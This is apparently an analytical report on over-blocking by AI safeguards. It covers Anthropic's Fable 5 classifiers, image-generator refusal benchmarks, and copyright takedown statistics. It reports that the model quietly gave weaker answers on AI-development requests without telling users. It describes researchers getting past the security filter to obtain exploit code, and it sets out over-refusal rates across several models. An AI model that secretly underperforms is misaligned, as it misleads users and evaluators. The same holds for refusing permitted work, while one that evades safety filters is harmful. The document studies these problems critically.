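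### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic had also added a safeguard on what it calls frontier LLM development, which means building the most advanced large language models. The company said it worried about speeding up other developers who might not take the same precautions. The original system card listed examples such as the infrastructure for training a model across many machines. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

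Fable didn't fall back to Opus on these requests. It answered them itself, but less well, and the user got no notice. Claburn quoted the methods that Anthropic listed:

- Prompt modification changes the text of the request before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors adjust the model's internal calculations while it writes.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on that changes how the model behaves.

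Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic argued that hiding a safeguard could make it more accurate. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the filter has to be robust, which takes time to get right. A hidden one, it argued, can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives. This is plausible, because a notice is useful to an attacker. The safety margin in biology exists partly to make up for such probing.

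But hiding the filter also makes its false positives almost impossible for users to find. Someone who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Fable had held back or made a mistake, and so had no reason to report it or reword the question. The bug reports about "hello!" existed only because Famulare could see that a fallback had happened. Few complaints about a hidden filter would therefore not be evidence that it had "very few false positives".

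Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, called the passage "the damaging part of the safety story". According to Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball described the policy as "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Other critics worried that academic researchers couldn't fairly test a model that might be quietly underperforming.

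Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead a project at Anthropic to build an AI scientist, complained that people building AI for research on Alzheimer's disease would get a weaker model. Anthropic said it was aiming at a narrow set of tasks and that most AI research would be unaffected. Neyshabur could have tested this with a few requests if the filter had been visible.

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic dropped the secrecy that Lambert and Ball had objected to, but kept the restriction itself. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and apologised. Flagged requests about AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests. The company warned that users might see more false positives because of the change. Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction too.

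### A stricter security filter in July

Fable 5 was available to the public for only three days. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's security filter. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

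Until then, Anthropic's evidence that its safeguards blocked harmful security requests had looked strong. At launch, it reported that an outside programme had paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that switches off all the safeguards, and that they had found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. Another outside tester had sent Fable harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none. The launch announcement included no comparable test with harmless security questions.

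Anthropic argued that Amazon's result wasn't dangerous because several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its view, Amazon's result fell only within the filter's safety margin, where the filter blocks routine defensive work as a precaution.

Anthropic trained a stricter classifier anyway, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, but didn't say how many more. If its account of the Amazon result is right, programmers got more false alarms from a classifier that blocked something free or cheaper models could already do. But Anthropic needed the government to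 lift the controls, and leaving the technique unblocked would have made that harder.

### The August biology update

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to block and what to allow, and spelled out harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the draft. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier on it.

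In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks, in which the classifier sends a request to Opus, fell by about 85% across its products. The company presented this as a large reduction in false positives, but the figure includes all biology fallbacks, even correct ones. If the new classifier still catches every dangerous or dual-use request that the old one caught, then roughly 85% or more of the original fallbacks were mistakes by Anthropic's own definition of what the filter should stop. If it misses some of those requests, the share of mistakes could be lower, and some of the drop came from weaker protection.

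The catch rate determines which of these happened. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it did not give a rate. Its help page says the Fable models pass on "a large fraction" of dual-use biology questions, so some evidently get through.

The update addressed over-blocking in two ways. Retraining made the classifier better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and Anthropic's illustration shows the blocking boundary moving further into the safety margin. A thinner margin leaves less room for error when somebody finds a clever new wording, even if the catch rate on a fixed test stays the same. Anthropic probably judged this acceptable because the questions it unblocked were so far from weapons work.

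Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical tasks. The headline of *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), which said Anthropic "reopens biology" on its top model, is true for patients and students, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

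Over-blocking therefore remains, but Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on something outside the forbidden subjects. When a vaccine researcher asks a legitimate virology question and gets Opus instead, the classifier has worked correctly by that definition. Like Seedance's ban on real faces, the rule covers harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and a more accurate classifier won't change that.

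### Later versions and verified professionals

Anthropic kept the arrangement for Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and the company's current help page describes the same rules for all three versions.

| Subject | At launch in June 2026 | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
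| Biology and chemistry | Most requests went to Opus 4.8 | Fewer fallbacks on everyday questions; many dual-use requests go to Opus 5 |
| Cybersecurity | Requests went to Opus 4.8 | Offensive techniques go to Opus 4.8; routine security work also has high fallback rates |
| Frontier AI development | Weaker answers without notice, then visible fallback | Visible fallback to Opus 5 for a narrow set of tasks |
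| Copying the model | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Outright block on attempts to extract the model's reasoning |

Users can now turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message and try again on Fable or send it to a weaker model.

Anthropic's explanation of its billing rules suggests that the security classifier, which it tightened in July, is now less accurate than the biology classifier, which it loosened in August. Developers pay for a request that the biology, distillation or AI-development classifier blocks before Fable has written anything, but not for early blocks in other areas, including security. Anthropic says that charging discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that its false positive rates were lowest in the three charged areas as of September 2026. Under these rules, a biologist whose harmless question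 sets off the classifier may pay for the block.

For work that the classifiers still stop, Anthropic's answer is to check the person. A classifier can't tell from a question about a virus whether a vaccine laboratory or a would-be attacker is asking, but an employer, a research record and an application form can help. The company has several programmes:

- Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations that defend important software access to Mythos 5 with the security safeguards lifted.
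- The Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet (a smaller Claude model) with looser biology safeguards.
- The Cyber Verification Program lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for fewer security blocks on Opus.

None of these removes the blocks on Fable itself. At launch, Anthropic had planned to offer a small number of biologists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but the later life sciences programme lists other models. A security consultant approved for the Cyber Verification Program gets a more permissive Opus, which is less capable than Fable. Anthropic says it will consider opening Fable-level access for defensive security and biology research, but it has not set a date.

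Verification is also easier for people backed by recognised institutions. Famulare could presumably show that he works on disease for the Gates Foundation. A freelance security tester or a student in a country with few recognised laboratories may find it harder to prove a good reason for asking, though the classifier treats their questions the same way as his.

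## Tests with harmless prompts: OVERT and Google's image models

Anthropic tested Fable's new biology classifier itself, and VN.ai's audit of image and video models counted only missed violations. To measure over-blocking from outside, researchers need harmless prompts that anyone can send to any model. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large set for image generators. The researchers wrote the prompts to look risky, and the products they tested refused between 2% and 52% of a sample. Users of Google's Nano Banana image models have since complained about refusals of much more ordinary requests, including one for an image of a farmer in a wheat field.

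### How the researchers made the prompts

OVERT contains 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, listed in the results table below. One is a request for a bloody dagger in a stage production of *Macbeth*, and another is for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

For seven of the categories, the researchers started from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of text prompts that includes harmless questions chat models tend to refuse. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each question into a request for a picture, so a question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request to draw his motor vehicle record. The existing prompts on violence and discrimination were too mild or too silly to trigger refusals, so Gemini wrote new ones from a template.

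The researchers then narrowed down the list:

1. Gemini labelled each prompt as harmless or harmful, and the researchers dropped the harmful ones. Two of the authors checked 100 prompts per category and agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every category.
2. Software removed near-duplicates.
3. The researchers sent each remaining prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open model, and kept only those it refused often enough. The required rate varied by category.

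The third step deliberately makes the test harder by removing prompts that are obviously safe. Models therefore probably refuse a much larger share of OVERT prompts than of everyday requests.

Gemini made the 1,785 harmful prompts by rewriting each prompt in OVERT-mini, a smaller set with 200 harmless prompts per category. The prompt for the *Macbeth* dagger, for example, became one for a photograph of a blood-soaked dagger beside a body. OVERT classes 4.5% of a sample of 200 rewritten prompts as harmless. The pairs are useful because a filter that reacts only to the word "dagger" will get one of the two prompts wrong.

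### Results by model and category

Cheng and colleagues tested Google's Imagen 3, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, FLUX1.1 Pro from Black Forest Labs and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Their count of five models includes DALL-E 3 twice, once through its API and once inside ChatGPT. They set FLUX to its strictest level and added a separate safety checker to Stable Diffusion.

Refusals look different from product to product, so the researchers counted them in different ways. For Imagen 3 and the DALL-E 3 API, they counted error messages. For ChatGPT, they looked for typical refusal wording, and for FLUX, they counted blacked-out images. For Stable Diffusion, they counted images that the safety checker flagged.

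The table gives the percentage of OVERT-mini's harmless prompts that each product refused in 2025. The last two rows cover the harmful prompts. A safe response is either a refusal or an image that at least two of three AI judges rated harmless.

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3 (API) | DALL-E 3 (ChatGPT) | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (individuals) | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
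| Privacy (public information) | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
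| **Average, harmless prompts** | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 48.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 3.0 |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts | 57.5 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 19.5 |

The type of filter explains some of the differences. FLUX checks the finished image, so it often blocks blood but often misses harm that isn't visible. It refused 86.5% of the harmless violence prompts, but only 10% of the harmful prompts about individuals' privacy. Stable Diffusion's checker compares the image with a short list of forbidden concepts, mostly sexual ones, and lets nearly everything else through.

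On illegal activities, FLUX and the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. One harmless prompt that was refused asked for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes. Its harmful counterpart, in which people in a warehouse chart similar routes on a map, was accepted. Changing the filter's threshold can't fix this, because the filter scored the harmless prompt as riskier than the harmful one.

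The copyright results depend heavily on what counts as harmless. OVERT treats the educational use of protected characters as fair use, so it counts a request for a classroom game with famous characters as harmless. Yet for every product except the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3, the AI judges labelled 16.5% to 24.5% of results from the harmless copyright prompts as harmful, and a studio's lawyers might agree with those labels.

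Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini reword the harmless prompts before sending them. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut Imagen 3's refusals from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. A user who asks for a smuggling game, for example, might get a picture of a delivery van instead of a refusal.

### Does safety have to cost usefulness?

OVERT plots each product's refusals of harmless prompts against its safe responses to harmful ones, with separate points for privacy, copyright, discrimination and the other five categories combined. A product that handled every harmful prompt safely and refused no harmless ones would be in the top left corner. The fitted curve rises towards the top right, so products that handled more harmful prompts safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean that both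 measures put the results in the same order.

Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. But the curve compares different companies' products, each at a single setting, so it doesn't show what would happen if one company improved its filter. A product's place on the curve can depend on how strict its filter is, how well the filter distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and whether the company forbids things labeled harmless in OVERT.

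The DALL-E 3 API doesn't fit the idea of a forced trade-off. It refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX and responded safely to more of the harmful ones. The comparison also covers only five products. Using the overall averages in the table, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.7, and five products in random order would give a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time. Without Stable Diffusion, which hardly filters anything, the correlation falls to 0.4.

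The two versions of DALL-E 3 are the closest example of one system at two levels of strictness. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT used the same filters as the API with stricter rules. If so, the stricter rules raised safe responses to harmful prompts by 15 percentage points, but raised refusals of harmless ones by 33. That trade-off would be specific to this system.

### Complaints about Nano Banana

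Nano Banana is Google's nickname for a series of image models in its Gemini family. One complaint on Google's developer forum closely resembles an OVERT prompt. In *Critical Usability Failure* (2026), a user describes asking Gemini for the "shadow of a king having a crown knocked off". Gemini refused, citing its rules on public figures, although the prompt named nobody. A reply suggested that Google was afraid of offending "a specific modern politician". Even if the king stood for a living politician, the picture would have been fairly mild satire.

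In a thread titled *Nano Banana Pro*, shops and designers selling lingerie and swimwear reported that Google's filters were blocking catalogue pictures, and that one of them could not generate a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Several had been using the image model instead of photo shoots and now had to hire models and studios again. The first poster asked Google to restore its settings from before 20 January.

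That date is six days after X stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. A user in another thread, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, guessed that the Grok scandal had scared Google. The timing fits, but nobody from Google confirmed it in either thread.

Some of the clothing requests are harder to judge than the users who posted them suggest. In *Nano Banana Pro suddenly blocking non-NSFW ecommerce underwear images with IMAGE_SAFETY error*, hm_park posted the full prompt for an underwear catalogue. It combined a product photo with a separate photo of a person's face and told the image model to keep that person's identity. The person may well have been a paid model who agreed to this. But someone making a sexualised picture of a colleague would upload the same kind of material, and the filter can't check whether the person consented.

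hm_park had switched off the adjustable safety settings, but a check on the finished image still blocked it. Someone who appeared to work for Google asked for the prompt and the reference images so that staff could reproduce the problem. The thread ends with hm_park asking whether there was any news.

Some odd refusals involve neither clothing nor politics. A paying subscriber wrote in *Nano Banana Pro in Flow* (2026) that harmless portrait prompts had been failing in Flow, a Google creative tool, since 15 July. The model would still draw a smiling woman on a white background, but not a smiling woman holding a notebook. "Farmer in a wheat field" failed too. A policy against notebooks seems unlikely, so this looks more like a fault, and another user in the thread also thought it was a glitch.

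### What the complaints add to OVERT

OVERT discarded prompts that Chameleon didn't refuse often enough, which would surely have included the farmer in a wheat field. A test made of risky-looking prompts measures how a filter handles difficult cases, but it can't detect when a filter has started to fail on easy ones.

The test also sends each prompt only once, and only as text. Many of the forum users were editing uploaded photos, and some got different results from one attempt to the next. One developer was building a service that shows parents how clothes would look on their children. In *Nconsistent PROHIBITED_CONTENT errors (False Positives) in Kids' Virtual Try-On Project*, the developer wrote that the same photo and the same prompt for a T-shirt would work once and fail the next time. There are good reasons to be strict about altering photos of children, but a filter that sometimes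 allows and sometimes blocks the same request is either blocking a harmless edit or allowing one it is meant to stop.

Users also notice when a filter changes. hm_park's prompts had worked a few weeks earlier. A benchmark score describes a product only on the day of the test, so it can't show that kind of change.

The developer forum threads can't be used to calculate a refusal rate, because people rarely post there when an image comes out fine. A dozen complaints could come from a few hundred wrongful blocks or from several million. Some complaints also describe errors, while others object to Google's rules. For example, someone in the clothing thread requested a "Mature Mode" for verified adults.

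### Newer image models

Nobody seems to have published OVERT scores for Nano Banana or for OpenAI's current GPT Image 2. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (October 2026) reused OVERT-mini to test a filter that can stop a harmful image partway through generation. The researchers adapted the filter with 200 of the prompts and tested it with the other 1,600, but only on two versions of Stable Diffusion. It still blocked some harmless prompts, particularly on the newer version, 3.5.

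The best recent figures for Nano Banana come from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), a study of stereotypes. The researchers wrote 1,831 neutral scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track, and requested three images of each. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, mostly in scenes connected with race, religion or profession. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3%.

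The 21.2% isn't a general refusal rate. The researchers built the scenes around known stereotypes, and some images may be missing because of technical failures. But GPT Image 2 produced images for nearly all of the same prompts, so whatever stopped Nano Banana 2 was specific to Google's product.

Google makes refusals hard to distinguish from faults. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a July 2026 test of copyright filters, found that Nano Banana had no error code for blocked content. The study had to count "UNKNOWN" as a refusal, after a manual check that it appeared for prompts that other models refused. Users face the same problem. In *Nano Banana is unusable because of the new safety filters*, someone whose prompt failed got only the code "IMAGE_OTHER".

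In October 2026, *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, which tests AI tools for interactive stories, reported that GPT Image 2 had also mistakenly refused to draw a game map for an escape from a mental hospital. According to the same paper, Claude Fable 5 flagged four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content".

Google could settle much of this with its own data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the February model card for Nano Banana 2, mentions work on reducing false positives but gives no refusal rate for images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the model Nano Banana 2 is based on, does include a test of "unjustified refusals" for text.

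Google is also under pressure to block more. On 30 July 2026 it added Nano Banana 2 to Google Earth, but withdrew the feature a day later because people were sharing generated images that appeared to break its rules. It plans to bring the feature back with stricter guardrails, according to *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026).

### A blank image changes the threshold

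Forum users often ran into trouble after uploading a picture. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that attaching an image can affect whether a chat model refuses a request, even when the image is blank. The researchers took 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as how to invent an online persona for a prank, and 655 harmful ones from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal in text models. They sent each request to 17 open models that can read images, first as text and then with a plain white image attached. Five of the models have a reasoning mode that can be on or off, which made 22 settings in all.

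To separate strictness from accuracy, the researchers borrowed two measures from signal detection theory. *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and *F* is the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first measure, *d′*, shows how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, *c*, is the refusal threshold, and a model with a lower value refuses more requests of both kinds.

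| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Threshold shift | Change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% | 0.69 stricter | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | 0.73 stricter | −0.34 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 43.6% → 20.2% | 93.9% → 69.6% | 0.85 looser | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Clean version | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | 0.85 looser | +0.01 |

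The blank image did little except lower Gemma's threshold for refusing requests. With the image, Gemma refused more than three times as many harmless requests and also more harmful ones, but it got no better at telling them apart. Gemma would therefore look safer with the image if tested only on harmful requests, and worse if tested only on harmless ones.

Qwen3-VL-2B's threshold moved by about the same amount, but the result was much worse. The model was already refusing 90% of the harmful requests, so it had little room to improve on them. Refusals rose by 34 percentage points on harmless requests and by less than 7 on harmful ones. The model also became worse at telling the two apart.

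The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. In the 14 settings where refusals clearly changed on both sets of requests, they rose on both or fell on both. An everyday photo had much the same effect as the blank image. Filler text of the same length didn't have that effect in most settings with a clear shift, but for Gemma it moved the threshold at least as far, so Gemma may have been reacting to the longer input rather than to the image itself.

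Nobody chose these shifts in the way a company chooses the threshold of a separate classifier. They came from the models' own training, and an unrelated attachment was enough to cause them. A developer who tests such a model only with text may therefore misjudge how often it refuses users who attach photos. The study didn't include Nano Banana or any other image generator, so it can't explain the complaints on Google's forum, but its results suggest that a future version of OVERT should include uploads.

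### Answering with a warning

Besides answering in full or refusing, a chat model can do the harmless part of a task and warn about the rest. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) call this safe completion and tested it in *DUAL-Bench*. They showed models pictures of written instructions, some of them dangerous, and asked only for a description of the image. When the instructions were dangerous, a good answer would describe the lettering and layout and warn about the danger without repeating the details.

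Hardly any model did this. Of the 18 models in the 2025 study, GPT-5-Nano had the best score, at 12.9%. GPT-5 scored 2.2% and simply answered in 97.2% of cases, while GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time. When the text in the picture was harmless, nearly all the models answered normally.

The low scores partly result from the definition. Repeating the question "How to make a bomb?" doesn't tell anyone how to make one, so a plain description without a warning isn't necessarily dangerous. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that their counts of refusals and safe completions partly overlap.

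Image generators could offer something similar. Nano Banana could have responded to hm_park's request by drawing the underwear on a mannequin and explaining why it left out the face. A shop might find that more useful than an error code, even if it still had to book a model.

### Training a model to tell the difference

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe their attempt at Huawei to make text models better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. They argue that over-refusal begins when a company trains a model to refuse harmful prompts. Each harmful prompt used in this training also makes the model more likely to refuse other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model represents them. A model can represent "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program, much like a question about killing.

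Their method adds a step before the usual safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts. In this step, they used 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 500 harmful ones to train the model to push its internal representations of the two groups apart.

LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, went from answering 59% of harmless OR-Bench prompts to answering 85%. Its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. Its scores on tests of general ability also fell, from 61% to 59% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. An AI judge preferred its answers to those of the normally trained model 46% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

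Most of the loss was therefore outside safety. OVERT's curve doesn't show this because it plots only safety against refusals. The results come from small text models, and larger ones might gain or lose more. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a related approach, which adds harmless training examples resembling the phrases that set off refusals. This also reduced over-refusal while keeping a strong defence against jailbreaks.

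Both methods retrain the model that writes the answer, so they wouldn't help with a separate filter like the one that blocked hm_park's finished pictures. A filter like that would need its own training examples of ordinary catalogue photos.

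## Bulk copyright notices at Google Search, WordPress.com and GitHub

Refused prompts usually leave no public trace, while a takedown notice has a sender, a target and a date, so a service can count its notices and report how it handled them. Generative AI companies make few such figures for copyright easy to find, but Google Search, WordPress.com and GitHub publish more. In 2025 copyright owners reported about 5 billion web addresses (URLs) to Google Search, which removed 54% of them from its results. WordPress.com, which hosts blogs and other websites, rejected 86% of the notices it received in the second half of the year. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, processed 2,661 notices that affected 47,228 projects.

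### What AI companies publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for copyright notices, though it gives exact counts for some other categories. For January to June 2026, it lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation.

The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish more in Europe. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the accompanying spreadsheets sort notices by alleged violation. The data cover only the EU, and the services listed include Sora 1, an older video generator, but not Sora 2. The spreadsheets therefore can't show how many studios or artists sent notices about the Sora 2 videos that caused the dispute in October 2025.

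OpenAI may soon have to disclose more. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and stricter duties apply from January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

Adobe received 480 intellectual property notices from the EU in 2025, including 229 about its stock photo library and 215 about Behance, where designers show their work (Adobe, 2026). Staff reviewed every notice by hand. The median response time was 33 hours for the photo library and 12 hours for Behance. Adobe's summary doesn't include the number of notices that led to a removal. Firefly, Adobe's image generator, isn't listed because it received no notices. Someone who objects to a Firefly image may well complain about the place where they found it, such as Behance.

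Midjourney's terms include a procedure for takedown notices and counter-notices, according to ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Terms of Service*, but the company doesn't seem to publish a count of them. A count would be useful in its dispute with Disney and Universal, since Midjourney argues that the studios should have sent notices about specific images.

X's *Copyright Notices* page covers notices and counter-notices on the social network, and X sends the notices it acts on to Lumen, a public archive. A total for X wouldn't show how many notices concerned pictures made by Grok. It is unclear whether xAI publishes separate figures for Grok, or whether the music generator Suno publishes any figures on notices.

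Even a full count would have a limit that doesn't apply to ordinary hosting. After a report, OpenAI can disable the link to a shared conversation or remove a custom chatbot from its store, but neither step stops the model from producing the same text or picture for someone else.

### Five billion URLs at Google Search

Google Search doesn't host the pages in its results, so a removal hides a page from searchers but leaves it online. *A DMCA “Bot War”*, from the piracy news site TorrentFreak, reports that the 2025 total came to more than 14 million URLs a day.

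A few companies that work for copyright owners sent most of them. Link-Busters, which acts for major book publishers, reported more than 3.2 billion URLs, or about 64% of the total. The next two senders, Rivendell and MG Premium, bring the share to about 80%. Such companies use software to find links and submit them in long lists. Requests to Microsoft's search engine Bing listed an average of 43 URLs each in the first half of 2026, based on the totals in the company's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*.

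| What Google did in 2025 | Share of reported URLs |
|---|---|
| Removed the URL from search results | 54% |
| Blocked in advance a URL that was not yet in its index | 35% |
| Nothing further, because someone had already reported the URL | 8% |
| Took no action after finding a problem with the report | 3% |

The 35% amounts to more than 1.7 billion links that Google had not yet crawled, meaning its software had not visited the pages and added them to the search index. Operators of pirate sites often open copies at new addresses. The senders' software finds or predicts those addresses, sometimes before Google finds them, and Google puts them on a block list so that they never appear in results.

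Advance blocking works well against a site that keeps changing addresses, but it makes mistakes hard to notice. The owner of a page that drops out of Google may see the fall in visitors and ask why, but a page that never appeared has no visitors from Google to lose. Google presumably also has less to check the claim against, since it hasn't crawled the page.

Leaving out duplicates and pages that were not in the index, Google removed about 95% of the URLs, so the 54% doesn't measure how many reports were accurate. The 95% doesn't either, because nobody outside Google knows how carefully it checks. TorrentFreak thinks an algorithm approves most requests unless something is clearly wrong.

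Every year, senders file clearly mistaken notices against Wikipedia entries, New York Times articles, dictionaries and government websites. Google usually catches these errors when the site is well known, but small blogs may be less protected. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean Google wrongly removed 2.7 million URLs in 2025. The actual rate could be lower, because Link-Busters concentrates on a narrow group of pirate book sites and has a good record for accuracy.

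### A hand check of automated notices

The most thorough check of such notices, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield), dates from 2016. It took a random sample from more than 108 million requests that services had passed to Lumen over six months, most of them concerning Google's web search. The researchers and a team of law graduates read the sampled requests, all of which appeared to come from automated systems, and judged nearly 30% to be of questionable validity.

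In about one request in 25, the material at the address did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Another 15% may not have identified the work or the material clearly enough. Other requests pointed to defunct websites or targeted material that might be fair use. The 30% is not a rate of wrongful removals, because a badly written request can still point to a pirated film, but the mismatches are firmer evidence of error.

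Faulty requests also had causes other than automation. In a separate sample from Google Image Search, mostly sent by individuals and small businesses, 70% of requests raised serious questions about their validity. One person had sent 53% of the requests in the sample, and the researchers thought all of hers were probably invalid. Excluding her requests, the share was about 36%.

Google helped fund the study but had no say in its methods or results. The findings can't simply be applied to 2025, because the main senders and their targets have changed. If the rate of one mismatch in 25 still held, Google would have received 200 million bad URLs that year.

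Urban and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen services and senders. Most of the services received few notices and had people review them. Services that received large numbers of automated notices had begun to process them automatically, which encouraged senders to automate further. Some services went beyond the DMCA's requirements by filtering uploads or letting trusted rights holders remove material directly.

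Giving selected senders a faster way to report can greatly increase both the number of reports and the share that lead to action. In early 2025 Cloudflare, which provides hosting and other internet services, gave several large rights holders an API so that their software could submit reports directly. According to Cloudflare's *Innovating to address streaming abuse*, copyright reports about websites on its hosting services rose from about 11,000 in the second half of 2024 to about 125,000 in the next six months. The number that led to action rose from 1,000 to 54,000, or from about 9% of reports to 43%. Cloudflare had made reporting easier and told the senders what a usable report should contain, which probably explains much of the increase, since piracy on those websites is unlikely to have grown elevenfold in half a year.

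### Why WordPress.com rejects most notices

WordPress.com's owner, Automattic, still has staff read each notice before they remove anything. In the second half of 2025 they handled 2,431 notices, 20% more than a year earlier.

Automattic rejects notices that are incomplete or abusive. An incomplete notice lacks something the DMCA requires, such as a clear description of the copyrighted work. An abusive notice may be complete but target fair use or material that copyright doesn't protect, or misstate who owns the work.

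Automattic considered 8% of notices abusive in both the second half of 2014 and the second half of 2024. Between those periods, the share that staff rejected as incomplete rose from 25% to 75%. Incomplete notices therefore account for most of the high rejection rate, and abusive ones for only a small part.

An incomplete notice can also concern real piracy, so the 86% is not a rate of false claims. Automattic's count of incomplete notices includes repeat notices about material it has already assessed or removed, and a sender who left out a detail can add it and resubmit. Automattic also counts a notice as successful if it suspends the site for another reason, such as spam, so the other 14% is not a rate of valid claims.

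### AI-generated notices about empty pages

Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) criticises companies that use AI to send notices in bulk. It names Enforcity, which sells takedown services to creators on the subscription site OnlyFans from $29 a month. Automattic received 838 notices from Enforcity in the second half of 2025 and could not act on any of them because the material didn't exist.

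Some of the notices pointed to empty pages, and others pointed to searches. On many websites, searching for a name produces an address that contains the name, even if the site has nothing about that person. Steve Blythe, Automattic's head of policy and process, said that the addresses Enforcity reported had the keywords already filled in and returned no results. Anyone who clicked on the link would have seen this immediately.

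These notices did little harm to WordPress.com's users, because there was nothing to remove. But Automattic's staff spent time on them that could have gone to genuine complaints, and the creators who paid Enforcity got nothing from them.

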